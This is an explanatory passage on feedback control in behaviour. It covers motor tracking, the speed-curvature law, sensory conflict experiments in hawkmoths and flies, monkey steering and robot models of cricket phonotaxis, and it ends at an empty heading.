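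The control model failed a harder test, in which Marken and Powers secretly reversed the mouse so that a movement that used to reduce the error now increased it. For about 0.4 seconds, both the person and the model made the error grow exponentially. The person then recovered, but the model did not until Marken and Powers added a second level of control, which reversed the first level's response when it detected runaway error.

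The runaway reveals the person's gain, *K*, which normal tracking hides. If the hand's velocity is −*K* times the error, reversing the mouse makes the error grow by a factor of *e* raised to the power *K*·*k*·*t* after *t* seconds. With *K*·*k* = 5 per second, the error is more than seven times as large after 0.4 seconds. Because *K* sets the growth rate, the experimenter can measure it directly from the cursor. The recovery is weaker evidence. It shows that the person has more than a fixed loop, but a single process that slowly relearned the direction of the mouse might also recover. Such a process would differ from parallel processes mainly in how quickly it coped with a second or third reversal.

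### Coordination without a coordinator

Walking or moving a hand uses many joints and muscles that could move separately, yet their movements are coordinated. One common explanation is a *motor program*, a stored set of commands. Another is a *coordinative structure*, a group of muscles that the nervous system links to act as a unit. Marken's 1991 article *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior* reports experiments in which neither was needed to explain the coordination.

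The participants controlled a cursor that could move in two dimensions, with a separate disturbance acting on each. By choosing the disturbances, the experimenter could make the hand move back and forth along a single line, as if its two directions of movement were linked. If one loop controls the horizontal error and another the vertical, then by the loop equations each component of the hand's movement is close to −*d*/*k* for its own disturbance. The hand therefore moves along one diagonal when the two disturbances are the same and along the other when they are opposite, so its apparent coordination reproduces the correlation between the disturbances.

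To distinguish this from a real link, the experimenter perturbed one dimension alone. A coordinative structure should have made the hand respond in the other dimension too, but the hand did so only when action in one dimension was linked to perception in the other. Suppose the computer adds half of any horizontal hand movement to the cursor's vertical position. A horizontal disturbance of 10 then makes the hand move −10 horizontally, which pushes the cursor down by 5, so the vertical loop moves the hand up by 5. The two loops remain separate inside the person, and the computer links them. The same reasoning applies to Pfeifer and Bongard's walking insect, whose legs affect one another through its weight.

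A simulation with independent feedback loops also reproduced the participants' movements accurately. Separate loops can therefore produce movements that look coordinated, and they probably did so in this task. This doesn't establish that people coordinate walking or speech in the same way, but the same method can be used to study other behaviours. The experimenter checks whether the body or the apparatus could transmit a disturbance from one part to another, then perturbs one part alone. When two loops control the same movement, as vision and touch may do in a hovering moth, the experimenter also needs an experiment that puts the loops in conflict.

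### Is the speed-curvature law an illusion?

When people draw curves, they slow down in tight bends. Across many movements, speed *v* is roughly proportional to κ^(−1/3), where κ is the curvature, so a bend eight times as tight halves the speed. Researchers call this the one-third power law. Some call it the two-thirds power law, because angular speed, *v*·κ, is proportional to κ^(2/3). The same pattern appears in eye movements, and one explanation is that the brain plans it.

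In 2017 two advocates of perceptual control theory argued that the law was a statistical artefact and an example of the behavioural illusion. The argument starts from how curvature is calculated. If *x* and *y* are the pen's coordinates, dots mark rates of change, and *D* stands for |*ẋÿ* − *ẏẍ*|, then κ = *D*/*v*³. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log *v* = ⅓ log *D* − ⅓ log κ.

This holds for any smooth curved path, whatever produced it. A researcher who regresses log *v* on log κ and leaves out log *D* will get a slope of −1/3 whenever *D* is unrelated to curvature. On this view, the exponent comes from the formula, and the curve does not influence the speed.

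The following year, a group of movement scientists rejected the argument on three grounds. The exponent varies with the shape people draw and with environmental factors, which a purely mathematical consequence shouldn't do. Data from crawling fruit fly larvae fit the law however one calculates curvature. And some movements don't follow the law. For example, a car on cruise control takes every bend at the same speed, so its slope is 0. The identity still holds for the car because *D* rises in exact proportion to curvature.

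The critics have the stronger argument, because an identity that is true of every movement cannot explain why people's movements follow the law and the car's do not. But we can use the identity to restate the problem more usefully, as why *D* stays nearly constant when people draw.

The law is real, but that does not make it evidence of a plan. Suppose a machine moves a pen left and right with one motor and up and down with another, each following a sine wave at the same frequency ω. If the waves are a quarter-cycle apart and have amplitudes *a* and *b*, the pen draws an ellipse and *D* equals *a*·*b*·ω³ at every moment. The machine follows the law exactly, although neither motor has any information about curvature.

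Studies of arm movement support a similar conclusion. Gribble and Ostry (1996), in *Origins of the Power Law Relation Between Movement Velocity and Curvature*, note that the arm's muscles and mechanics can strongly affect how it moves, which weakens the case for attributing the power law to central planning. Schaal and Sternad (2001), in *Origins and violations of the 2/3 power law in rhythmic 3D movements*, found that people departed further from the law as they traced larger patterns. Smooth oscillations at the joints, combined with the arm's geometry, could explain the departures, and Schaal and Sternad concluded that the law was probably a by-product of smooth movement. In *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories* (2025), people drew complex shapes from memory without seeing their hands. Their speed fell more steeply with curvature than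 the law predicts and levelled off where the line was nearly straight. This pattern roughly matches the *minimum-jerk* principle, under which people move in a way that keeps changes in acceleration small.

### The prediction illusion

Perceptual control theorists have also questioned whether behaviour that looks predictive requires prediction. They dispute theories such as *active inference*, in which the brain continually predicts its sensory input. In 2025 Warren Mansell, Tauseef Gulrez and Michael Landman published *The prediction illusion*, subtitled "perceptual control mechanisms that fool the observer", in Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences.

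Parr, Ramstead and Friston presented the other side's view in the same journal that year, in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*. They describe motor commands as predictions of the signals that will come from the muscles and joints. Reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem then move the body until the signals match the predictions. They regard this as largely compatible with perceptual control theory. They mention that Mansell disagrees in his article, but don't answer him in detail.

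The disagreement is partly about words. Let *r* be the value towards which a loop drives its input, so that *o* = *G*(*r* − *q*). Perceptual control theorists call *r* a reference and active inference theorists call it a prediction, but the equation and the movements are the same. Parr and colleagues add that a "prediction" in their sense is not necessarily a forecast of the future, and they derive the basic unit of perceptual control theory from their own equations for a body that settles very quickly. The theories differ more over the perceived signal, which is a transformation of sensory data in perceptual control theory and a belief combining those data with prior expectations in active inference. In active inference, confidence in the prediction also sets the loop's gain.

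An observer could see a forecast in behaviour that involves none, or only a very modest one. Suppose a target moves at 10 centimetres per second and a person takes 0.2 seconds to respond. If the person's hand copied the target's position, it would trail by 2 centimetres. If the person instead responds to the target's position plus its velocity multiplied by 0.2 seconds, the lag disappears, and the person seems to know where the target will be. Perceptual control theorists could describe this as control of a perception that includes velocity. Parr and colleagues describe a similar use of velocity and acceleration as projecting a short distance into the future. Observing someone track a steadily moving target cannot show which description is right, and perhaps no observation should, because both specify the same calculation.

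An experimenter can test for a different mechanism, a stored forecast of the target's path, by making the target reverse suddenly. A hand guided by the target's velocity carries on for 0.2 seconds after the reversal, which puts it 2 centimetres past the turning point when the target is 2 centimetres back the other way. If the target always reverses at the same place, velocity-based control should produce this 4-centimetre gap every time. A person who learned the pattern would close the gap with practice, and would then turn back on the first trial in which the target kept going.

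## Hawkmoths and flies: separating two senses that steer together

The person steadying a cursor used only sight, but many animals steer by two senses at once. Good control then hides how much each sense contributes, as well as how strongly the animal responds.

The tobacco hawkmoth, *Manduca sexta*, feeds at dusk and by moonlight. It hovers in front of a flower and drinks through its proboscis, a tube longer than its body. When the wind moves the flower, the moth sways with it. The moth can see the petals move and feel the nectary, the part that holds the nectar, move against its proboscis. Someone who films the moth and flower swaying together can't tell whether the moth is following by sight, touch or both.

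Experimenters can't test touch alone by blindfolding the moth and seeing how well it manages, because insect flight requires vision, as Roth, Hall and colleagues point out in *Parallel visual and mechanosensory pathways mediate flower-tracking in the hawkmoth Manduca sexta*. Removing touch is easier, but the result is misleading unless the experimenter allows for the feedback loop.

### Two loops, one number

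Let *r* be the position of the flower and *y* the position of the moth. Both senses respond to the gap between them, *r* − *y*. Let *A* be the loop strength for sight, meaning how far the moth moves for each unit of gap it sees, and let *B* be the same for touch. If the moth adds the two commands, then

*y* = *A*(*r* − *y*) + *B*(*r* − *y*),

and collecting the terms in *y* gives

*y*/*r* = (*A* + *B*)/(1 + *A* + *B*).

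*A* and *B* enter this formula only as a sum. A moth covers 0.8 of the flower's movement if *A* = 3 and *B* = 1, if *A* = *B* = 2, or if it ignores touch and *A* = 4. Longer recordings of ordinary tracking would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not separate *A* from *B*.

A *conflict experiment* gives two senses different information about the same thing. If the petals are at *p* and the nectary is at *n*, the moth sees the gap *p* − *y* and feels the gap *n* − *y*, so

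*y* = (*A*·*p* + *B*·*n*)/(1 + *A* + *B*).

Moving only the petals now gives *A*/(1 + *A* + *B*), and moving only the nectary gives *B*/(1 + *A* + *B*).

| What the experimenter does | *A* = 3, *B* = 1 | *A* = *B* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves petals and nectary together | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Moves only the petals | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Moves only the nectary | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Removes touch, then moves the flower | 0.75 | 0.67 |
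| Removes sight, then moves the flower (if the moth could still fly) | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The two conflict results are enough to calculate both loop strengths. If the moth covers a fraction *v* of the petals' movement and a fraction *t* of the nectary's, then *A* = *v*/(1 − *v* − *t*) and *B* = *t*/(1 − *v* − *t*). For the moth in the middle column, *A* is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and *B* is 0.2/0.2 = 1.

Real moths also lag behind the flower, and the lag matters more when the flower moves quickly. A delay of 50 milliseconds is a twentieth of a cycle at 1 hertz (cycles per second) but half a cycle at 10 hertz. At 10 hertz, the moth would therefore move left as the flower moved right. Researchers account for this by measuring a separate *A* and *B* at each frequency and writing each as a complex number, which has both a size and a phase (the lag or lead as a fraction of a cycle). The formulas stay the same,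 but the sizes no longer always add. For example, two responses of 0.5 that are a quarter of a cycle apart combine to 0.71 instead of 1.

### The two-part flower

Hall, Sponberg and Daniel described an early version of the experiment in *Fusion of proboscis mechanoreception and vision contributes to flower tracking*. They separated the face of a robotic flower from its nectary and moved it with a sum of sine waves from 0.2 to 20 hertz. This signal tests many frequencies in one flight and would be harder for the moth to anticipate than a single regular swing. Georgia Tech's *Moths slow their brains to track flowers in low light* (2015) reports that moths can track reliably up to about 10 hertz.

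Roth, Hall and colleagues (2016) later reported the full experiment in *Integration of parallel mechanosensory and visual pathways resolved through sensory conflict*. They moved the petals and nectary together in some flights and separately in others while freely flying moths fed. A University of Washington news release reports that the moths generally swayed with the nectary when only it moved, and swayed slightly when only the petals moved. According to the review *Fuelling on the wing*, this species gives distinctly less weight to sight than to touch when the flower moves at less than 2 hertz.

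The moths' slight sway with the petals counts against the idea that one sense took control, because they should then have followed that sense fully and ignored the other. Addition makes a stricter prediction, that the response to the petals alone plus the response to the nectary alone should equal the response to the whole flower, in both size and phase. Roth and colleagues found that a model of this kind, *linear summation*, described the moths' behaviour. They then used it to predict what moths would do when the petals and nectary both moved in quite different ways, and a different set of moths behaved as predicted. This is better evidence than a good fit to the first set of flights, because the prediction could have failed.

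The result describes how the moth's movement depends on its sensory input, so it does not show where in the moth the two signals are added or rule out very fast switching between the senses.

Roth and colleagues also conclude that each pathway is sufficient for tracking by itself. The moths barely moved with the petals when the nectary stayed still because, whenever they moved away from it, they felt the gap and steered back. A moth with *A* = 2 and *B* = 6 covers only 0.22 of the petals' movement when the nectary stays still, but with no sense of touch it would cover 0.67 of the flower's movement. The moths always had both senses, so the claim of sufficiency comes from the model.

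Other species may weigh the senses differently. *Fuelling on the wing* reports that in the day-flying hummingbird hawkmoth, *Macroglossum stellatarum*, conflicting touch cues reduced visual tracking by only 6 per cent. A moth that feeds in daylight might plausibly rely more on its eyes, but the review calls this speculative because the comparison rests on two species from different subfamilies.

### What removing a sense leaves out

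In the moth with *A* = 3 and *B* = 1, touch supplies 0.2 of the total 0.8, a quarter of the movement. Removing touch lowers tracking only from 0.8 to 0.75, so an experimenter who used this drop to measure touch's share would put it at about 6 per cent.

The drop is small because sight compensates for most of the loss of touch. With both senses working, the gap between moth and flower is 0.2 of the flower's movement, and sight contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Without touch, the gap grows to 0.25, and sight contributes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Sight contributes more because the moth sees a larger gap, not because it has learned anything or changed its response to what it sees.

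Subtracting one formula from the other gives the size of the understatement. Removing touch lowers tracking by

*B*/[(1 + *A*)(1 + *A* + *B*)],

which is the contribution of touch divided by 1 + *A*. The stronger the remaining sense, the less the removed one seems to matter. With *A* = *B* = 50, each sense supplies half the movement, yet removing either lowers tracking by only about 0.01. This is useful to the moth. Roth and colleagues call it robustness via redundancy, and in an abstract of that name Roth, Sponberg and Daniel, in *Robustness Via Redundancy*, describe how the same redundancy confounds attempts to identify what each pathway contributes.

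The rule has an exception at frequencies where the remaining sense lags badly. If sight has a strength of 0.5 but responds half a cycle late, *A* is −0.5 and 1 + *A* is 0.5, so removing touch changes tracking by twice what touch had contributed.

Ablation does give information about the missing part. A tracking score of 0.75 without touch gives *A* = 0.75/0.25 = 3, the score of 0.8 with touch gives *A* + *B* = 4, and the difference is *B* = 1. But this assumes that the operation leaves sight and flight unaffected, and it needs very precise scores. If each score could be off by 0.01, *B* could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, while the same uncertainty in the two conflict scores puts it between about 0.86 and 1.17. The raw drop in score is still useful for a different purpose, which is to show how well a moth would do without touch.

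### One loop inside another

Sight and touch in the feeding moth are *parallel* because both measure where the flower is. Other senses measure only the animal's own movement. A fly's halteres, for example, are balancing organs that sense when its body turns. If the fly turns because of something it saw, the halteres respond to the turn, and their signal modifies the next movement. Engineers call this feedback loop *nested* inside the visual one.

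In the notation used for the moth, a nested sense with strength *B* opposes the animal's movement whatever the target does:

*y* = *A*(*r* − *y*) − *B*·*y*, so *y*/*r* = *A*/(1 + *A* + *B*).

This is the formula for a moth whose nectary stays still. With *A* = 3 and *B* = 1, the animal follows 0.6 of the target's movement, and removing the nested sense raises this fraction to 0.75. Someone who wrongly assumed that the loops were parallel would conclude that the sense hinders tracking.

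The benefit appears only when the formula includes time. The halteres act after about 5 milliseconds and the visual system after about 30, so the halteres can restrain a turn before the eyes register it. This lets the fly respond strongly to what it sees without overshooting. Removing this sense may therefore do much more harm than the simple formula predicts, and flies without working halteres cannot fly stably.

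Hawkmoths have no halteres, but their antennae have a similar role. *The roles of vision and antennal mechanoreception in hawkmoth flight control* (2018) reports that vision did not compensate when moths lost the mechanical sense in their antennae. The antennae cannot detect the flower's position, so the two senses were not interchangeable flower sensors. A reviewer of the paper suggested that removing an inner loop had made the outer tracking loop less effective.

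Cellini and Mongeau (2022), in *Nested mechanosensory feedback actively damps visually guided head movements in Drosophila*, found a way to measure a nested loop without removing any organ. When the scene around a flying fruit fly rotates, the fly turns its body and head to follow, which steadies the image on its eyes. Cellini and Mongeau glued flies to pins. Ten flies hung between two magnets and could turn freely left and right. For another nine, the pin held the body rigidly, so they could move only their heads. Both groups saw a striped pattern swing from side to side at seven frequencies from 0.7 to 10.6 hertz.

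The flies with fixed bodies moved their heads much further. They regularly turned them more than 10 degrees and often reached the limit of the neck joint, at about 15, while free flies rarely went beyond 5. An observer might well think that the fixed flies had learned to compensate with their heads. The model of Cellini and Mongeau gives a simpler explanation. Let *s* be the rotation of the scene, *b* the turn of the body and *h* the turn of the head relative to the body. The eyes register what is left over, *s* − *h* − *b*, so

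*h* = *V*(*s* − *h* − *b*) + *M*·*b*,

where *V* is the head's response to what the fly sees and *M* its response to the felt turning of the body. Solving for *h* gives

*h* = [*V*(*s* − *b*) + *M*·*b*]/(1 + *V*).

Fixing the body sets *b* to zero and removes both the feeling of turning and the body's help in steadying the image. Losing that help is enough to change how far the head turns. If the scene rotates by 20 degrees and *V* is 1, a fixed fly turns its head 10 degrees. If a free fly's body turns 12 degrees, only 8 are left to correct, so its head turns 4, even though its response to vision is the same as the fixed fly's.

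Cellini and Mongeau tested this part with a replay. They took the average body movement of the free flies, subtracted it from the moving pattern, and showed the result to four flies with fixed bodies. These flies saw roughly what a free fly would see, without turning. Their head movements at low frequencies shrank, as the model predicted, but across the whole range they were still larger than those of free flies. (The two fastest frequencies were beyond the display.)

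Something other than vision therefore had to account for the rest. For the same visual error, a free fly's head moved only about 0.4 times as far as a fixed fly's, and about 20 degrees earlier in phase. In the worked example, that factor reduces the head's turn from 4 degrees to 2.3. Cellini and Mongeau attribute the reduction to *damping* by a sense of body movement, probably in the halteres, though they did not identify the organ experimentally.

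Alternatively, the rigid pin might make flies respond more strongly to what they see, in which case *V* would differ between the groups and *M* could be zero. The best evidence against this comes from saccades, the occasional fast turns that flies make. Earlier work suggests that flies don't use vision to adjust a saccade once it has started, so a change in *V* should matter little. Yet the heads of fixed flies took about eight times as long to settle after a saccade as those of free flies. Saccades made in the dark followed similar paths.

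### The same turn, made by a motor

If *M* were a fixed property of the fly, the head should respond to a given turn of the body whatever caused it. Cellini and Mongeau mounted six flies on a motor and turned them through movements they had recorded from free flies. They attached the striped pattern to the same motor, so the flies felt the turns but did not see them.

The heads hardly responded, with an estimated *M* nearly ten times smaller than in flies that turned themselves. The head's movement was also only loosely related to the body's. Their *coherence*, which is 1 when a linear rule fully predicts one movement from the other, was about 0.5, compared with nearly 1 for responses to the moving pattern. Anaesthetised flies on the same motor moved their heads even less, so the active flies' small response was not just the head swinging on the neck.

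A linear system with fixed gains cannot do this, because equal inputs must produce equal outputs. The fly seems to have a *gate* that lets the signal from the body through only when the fly makes the turn itself. The gate might depend on a copy of the fly's own steering command, or on the visual motion that normally comes with a turn. The experiment could not distinguish these possibilities, because flies on the motor stopped flying almost immediately if what they saw conflicted with how they were turning.

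The motor experiment is cleaner in one respect, since the experimenter sets the body's movement exactly. But someone who had done only that experiment would have concluded that feeling the body turn has almost no effect on the head. Opening the loop can change the mechanism the experimenter wants to measure.

### When the weights change

The moth's weights also change with the light. Georgia Tech's *Multisensory Integration is Luminance-Dependent* (2024) describes a follow-up that used the two-part flower at light levels spanning four orders of magnitude. Sight and touch added linearly throughout. As the light faded, the moths responded less to sight and more to touch, by amounts that depended on how fast the flower was moving, and overall tracking stayed about as good. An observer could easily miss this shift, because the algebra shows that a moth that goes from *A* = 3 and *B* = 1 in bright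 light to *A* = 1 and *B* = 3 in dim light tracks a normal flower at 0.8 both times.

The moths' reliance on each sense also depends on the speed of the movement. Sharma and Sponberg report in *Context Dependent Sensing and Robust Integration of Visual and Mechanosensory Stimuli* that at 0.3 lux, about the light of a moonlit night, touch had the higher gain for slow movements and sight for fast ones. At 300 lux, or early twilight, the crossover occurred at a different frequency. A claim that touch outweighs sight therefore needs to specify a frequency and a light level.

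The method still works when the weights change this slowly. Sponberg describes the moth's response as linear and constant over tens of seconds, so an experimenter can measure the weights at one light level and then again at another. It would be more of a problem if the conflict itself changed the weights, as when a person who notices that a film is out of sync stops trusting the sound.

The test of addition detects some such changes. Suppose a moth normally has *A* = 3 and *B* = 1 but halves *A*, its weight on sight, whenever petals and nectary disagree. The two conflict responses are then 0.43 and 0.29, which add up to 0.71 instead of the 0.8 in ordinary tracking. But if the moth shifts weight from sight to touch, so that *A* and *B* both become 2, the responses are 0.4 and 0.4, which still add up to 0.8. The test would miss this change, and the experimenter would report equal weights for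 a moth that normally relies three times as much on sight as on touch.

Varying the size of the disagreement can show whether conflict itself changes the weights. If it does, they should move back towards their usual values as the conflict shrinks. Sutton, Demir and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic modulation of visual and electrosensory gains for locomotor control*, tested this in the glass knifefish, which keeps its place inside a moving refuge by sight and by sensing electric fields. Their apparatus controlled the two senses independently. The size of the conflict had no significant effect on the gains, although the fish did change them when one sense became less reliable. The same may not hold for moths, but the result makes this worry less serious for this kind of experiment.

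Bigge, Grittner and Stöckl (2025), in *Integration of parallel pathways for flight control in a hawkmoth*, set two visual pathways of the hummingbird hawkmoth against each other. Which pathway prevailed depended on how much its cues matter for safe flight, not on which cue was larger. A model that gives each pathway one constant weight, measured with a single pair of patterns, could miss such a ranking.

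### Two monkeys with a joystick

Conflict experiments need two inputs that the experimenter can move independently. An animal steering by a single visible error has only one, so the experimenter needs another way to separate its systematic response from its random variation. Egger, Keemink and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *Context-dependence of deterministic and nondeterministic contributions to closed-loop steering control* with two macaques that used a joystick to steer across a simulated plain towards a distant red target.

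They modelled the joystick's position at each moment as a weighted sum of recent steering errors:

*r*(*t*) = ∫ *k*(*τ*)[*x*(*t* − *τ*) + *n*(*t* − *τ*)] d*τ*.

Here *x* is the angle between the target and the monkey's heading, *n* is random error in the monkey's estimate of that angle, and the *kernel*, *k*(*τ*), is the weight the monkey gives to an error from *τ* seconds ago. The part that depends on *x* is the deterministic contribution, and the part that depends on *n* is the random one.

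As in the cursor task, ordinary regression misleads here because it assigns weight to errors that had not happened yet. Egger and colleagues avoided this by building the kernel from 56 overlapping bumps, all at positive delays of up to nearly five seconds. They fitted the weights to 100 trials and tested them on the rest. In the test, the model received only the starting direction and the target's path, so the errors it responded to depended on its own earlier steering.

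A linear kernel accounted for a large part of the steering. Its shape resembled that in older models, where the steering error pushes the hand, which behaves like a weight on a spring with some drag. Researchers had usually treated the stiffness and drag as roughly constant properties of the arm. Egger and colleagues found that they differed strongly between a task in which the target jumped to a new place every few seconds and one in which it drifted slowly. But the random part of the steering had much the same form in both tasks and both monkeys, and that form closely matched earlier results from people.

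The comparison cannot show which difference between the tasks changed the kernel, because in the drifting task the monkeys also had to keep their eyes on a fixed point and the experimenters added jitter to the display. Restricting the kernel to past errors still leaves some bias if a misjudgement lasts longer than the response delay, and that bias could differ between a jumping target and a drifting one.

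If the difference is real, it could still come from the arm, since people and monkeys can stiffen a limb by tensing opposing muscles. An experimenter could check by giving the joystick a small, sudden push during each task. For the first few hundredths of a second, before the nervous system can react, the arm's resistance depends only on its mechanics and on how tense the muscles already are. If that resistance were the same in both tasks, the difference would have to be in how the monkey turns what it sees into a motor command.

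## Crickets walking to a song: robot models against recordings

A hovering moth follows a flower using signals from its eyes and proboscis. A female cricket appears to need an extra step, because she walks towards some sounds and ignores others. Male field crickets sing by rubbing their front wings together, and females that are ready to mate walk to the singer, a behaviour called *phonotaxis*. In *Gryllus bimaculatus*, the species used in most of these experiments, each closing of the wings makes a pulse of sound about 20 milliseconds long at about 4.8 kilohertz. The male groups several pulses into a chirp and repeats the chirp two or three times a second. *Pulses patterns paths* (Hedwig, 2007) reports that females respond best when the pulses start 34 to 42 milliseconds apart, and do not respond when the pulses come much faster or slower.

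The natural reading is that the female does three things in order:

1. She recognises the song of her own species.
2. She works out which side it comes from.
3. She steers that way.

Biologists had evidence for this order. In *Robot models of cricket auditory behaviour*, Webb and Reeve describe an experiment in which a song came from directly above the cricket, giving no direction, while a continuous tone came from one side. The cricket turned away from the tone, although the total sound was louder on that side. She seemed to be turning towards the ear at which the tone masked the song less. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* describes another experiment in which the song again came from above, but the sound from the side was an unattractive pattern interleaved with the song. These females steered towards the added sound, which suggests that recognising the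 song allowed them to steer.

### A robot with no recogniser

In the early 1990s the roboticist Barbara Webb built a robot to find out how much of this a simpler mechanism could do. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*, the first version was made of Lego, and a later one used a small wheeled Khepera robot with a custom hearing circuit that could respond to real cricket song.

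The hearing circuit copies an unusual feature of the cricket, the air tubes that connect its ears. The ears are on the front legs, only 1 or 2 centimetres apart, while the sound has a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, so it is almost equally loud at both. Because of the tubes, each eardrum vibrates according to the difference between the sound outside it and the sound that has travelled through the body. Webb and Reeve describe a simplified version with two microphones 18 millimetres apart. The circuit delays each microphone's signal by 53 microseconds and subtracts it from the other's.

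Suppose a sound of frequency *f* takes a time τ to travel from the nearer microphone to the farther one, and the circuit's delay is *T*. If each microphone picks up a wave of amplitude 1, the two outputs have amplitudes of

2|sin(π*f*(*T* + τ))| on the near side and 2|sin(π*f*(*T* − τ))| on the far side.

At 4.7 kilohertz, *T* is a quarter of a cycle. A sound from directly to one side also takes a quarter of a cycle to cross the gap, so the near output is 2 and the far output is 0. For a sound 30 degrees from straight ahead, the outputs are 1.85 and 0.77. If that sound has twice the frequency, both outputs are 1.41, so the robot cannot tell left from right.

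When Webb's team played two songs at different frequencies at once, the robot was consistently more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kilohertz. It had no frequency filter and no mechanism for choosing between songs, but it could locate the 4.7-kilohertz song better. An observer who saw only where the robot went would naturally say that it preferred that song.

The early robots treated the rhythm of the song in a similar way. In outline, their steering worked like this:

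1. The ear nearer the sound gives the stronger output.
2. A model neuron on that side therefore reaches its firing threshold sooner than the one on the other side.
3. Whichever neuron fires first makes the robot turn towards its own side.
4. The neuron has to fall quiet before the start of another pulse can cause another turn.

The fourth step makes the robot selective. Suppose a chirp lasts 250 milliseconds, its pulses and gaps are equally long, and the neuron needs 15 milliseconds of quiet to recover. Pulses that start every 10 milliseconds have gaps of only 5 milliseconds, so they merge into one long sound and cause one turn. Pulses that start every 42 milliseconds cause six turns, and those that start every 90 milliseconds cause about three because fewer fit into the chirp. The robot turns most to the rhythm that crickets prefer, although no part of it measures rhythm.

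Webb (2000) says in *What does robotics offer animal behaviour?* that the first robot was crude but was enough to show that one mechanism could produce both the approach and the selectivity. A later version with a more realistic neuron model reproduced experiments that biologists had taken to demonstrate a recognition mechanism. She suggested that recognition might be only the ability to locate a song, and that an "unrecognised" song was one that failed to drive the locating circuit. She also suggested that a brain neuron whose firing matched the crickets' preferences, and which looked like the recogniser, might play no direct part in the behaviour.

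The robot was a good challenge to the three-step reading. Biologists had inferred that female crickets have a recogniser because the females approach some songs and not others, but the robot did the same without one. This result did not show which of the two mechanisms crickets have.

### Steering before recognition

If crickets steer using the timing circuit, they should turn towards the leading side when two speakers play the same song with one slightly ahead. Experimenters introduced leads of a few milliseconds, far longer than the few hundredths of a millisecond that sound takes to pass between a cricket's ears, and the crickets did not reliably turn that way. They did steer towards the louder speaker when the difference was only 1 or 2 decibels. Webb and Reeve accept that this counts against the idea that crickets compare onset times.

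Experiments by Berthold Hedwig and James Poulet at Cambridge soon cast doubt on the three-step reading too. They held female crickets in place on top of a 3-gram foam ball floating on a stream of air. A walking cricket turned the ball with her legs, and an optical sensor underneath recorded its movement in steps of about an eighth of a millimetre. Two speakers stood 45 degrees to her left and right. Because she could not turn her body, her steering had no effect on what she heard. This open-loop setup let them repeat exactly the same sound many times and average the responses.

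Earlier trackballs were heavier, and crickets on them seemed to turn towards a new direction only after hearing a whole chirp. On the light ball, they began to steer 55 to 60 milliseconds after a pulse started. A recogniser needs at least two pulses to measure the interval between them, and in a song with a 42-millisecond interval the second pulse is still sounding when the steering starts. Hedwig concludes that pattern recognition cannot be directly involved in such a fast response.

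Hedwig and Poulet then played alternate pulses from the left and right speakers. The crickets walked straight ahead overall, but they steered left and right in turn, once for each pulse. Someone who saw only the path would think that the two sounds had cancelled out or that the cricket was ignoring both. When the researchers split the six pulses of each chirp between the speakers in other proportions, the crickets' deviation shrank steadily from 6:0 through 5:1 and 4:2 to 3:3. *Complex auditory behaviour emerges from simple reactive steering* contrasts these results with the current view that crickets locate a song by comparing the outputs of recognisers on the left and right. The cricket's course seems to be the sum of many small turns, so she need not calculate a heading.

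These results do not completely rule out recognition. The crickets had usually heard several chirps already, so an earlier chirp might have let them respond quickly to later ones.

### A slow process that sets the gain of a fast one

Poulet and Hedwig played crickets a single 120-millisecond pulse, which has no internal rhythm. On its own, the pulse produced little or no steering. When they put it in place of every fourth chirp of an attractive song, the crickets steered towards it as strongly as towards a normal chirp. When they played the pulses straight after ten seconds of song, the crickets steered towards them at first, but the response faded within about five seconds.

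Their explanation, published in 2005, is that a fast process steers towards almost any sound, while a slower process recognises the song and raises the fast one's gain. If *L* and *R* are the strengths of the signals from the two ears, the turn to the left is proportional to

*m*(*L* − *R*),

where *m* is small until the cricket has heard the right song and then rises over 2 to 5 seconds. This has the same form as the light steering in Steels's robots, in which the state of the battery set *m*. If *m* decayed with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, a pulse one second after the song would still produce about half the full response, while one five seconds after it would produce about 4 per cent.

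Hedwig points out that the nervous system may not calculate *L* − *R*. If each side sends its own command to the legs, the body turns according to the difference between the two commands, much as a Braitenberg vehicle does because its wheels share a chassis.

| Experiment | Recognise, locate, steer | Timing circuit alone | Fast steering with variable gain | Crickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses from alternate sides | No turn until the chirp is recognised | Turn to each pulse | Turn to each pulse while the gain is high | Turned to each pulse |
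| Long pulse alone | No turn | Weak turn | Weak turn | Little or no turn |
| Long pulse within a song | No turn | Same weak turn | Strong turn | Strong turn |
| Long pulse just after a song | No turn | Same weak turn | Strong turn that fades | Strong turn that faded |

The third and fourth rows rule out the timing circuit as a complete account. Its response to a pulse depends only on the last few milliseconds, but something in the cricket must stay changed for seconds after a song. The same rows rule out a recogniser that must accept each chirp before the cricket can turn. They would fit a recogniser that, after accepting a song, let the cricket steer towards anything for several seconds, but that is equivalent to the variable-gain account.

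Tolerance in recognising the song may help crickets because echoes and vegetation blur it. Bent and Hedwig (2021), in *Tolerant pattern recognition*, imitated this blurring with odd chirps, which had the normal pitch and length but no separate pulses. They alternated normal chirps with either odd chirps or silence. With silence in between, the crickets' total steering was 28 per cent of its level for an unbroken normal song. With odd chirps, it was 59 per cent. The difference came from steering in response to the odd chirps. On the trackball, steering speed rose by 4.4 centimetres per second after a normal chirp and by 3.6 after the odd chirp that followed it, compared with 0.2 when silence followed.

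Bent and Hedwig say that one normal chirp every 5.6 seconds is enough to have an effect. That figure comes from sequences with 14 odd chirps for each normal one. It is rough, because sequences with nine odd chirps for each normal one, which should have worked better, did not differ significantly from odd chirps alone.

In another experiment, they played the normal chirps from one side and the odd chirps from the other, and the crickets still turned towards the odd ones. A general pull towards the side of the normal chirps cannot explain this. The finding also complicates Hedwig's earlier scheme, which had a separate recogniser on each side of the body. Either each recogniser affects steering on both sides, or there is only one. Bent and Hedwig leave open whether hearing the song raises the gain of steering or temporarily makes the recogniser less strict. Recording from the recogniser during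 odd chirps could distinguish the two, because only a less strict recogniser should start responding to those chirps.

Their results suggest that choice tests can give a misleading measure of preference. If a researcher plays an attractive song on the left and a poor one on the right, hearing the attractive song may make the cricket respond to the poor one. The poor song may then appear more attractive than it would if played alone.

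### Recordings from the brain

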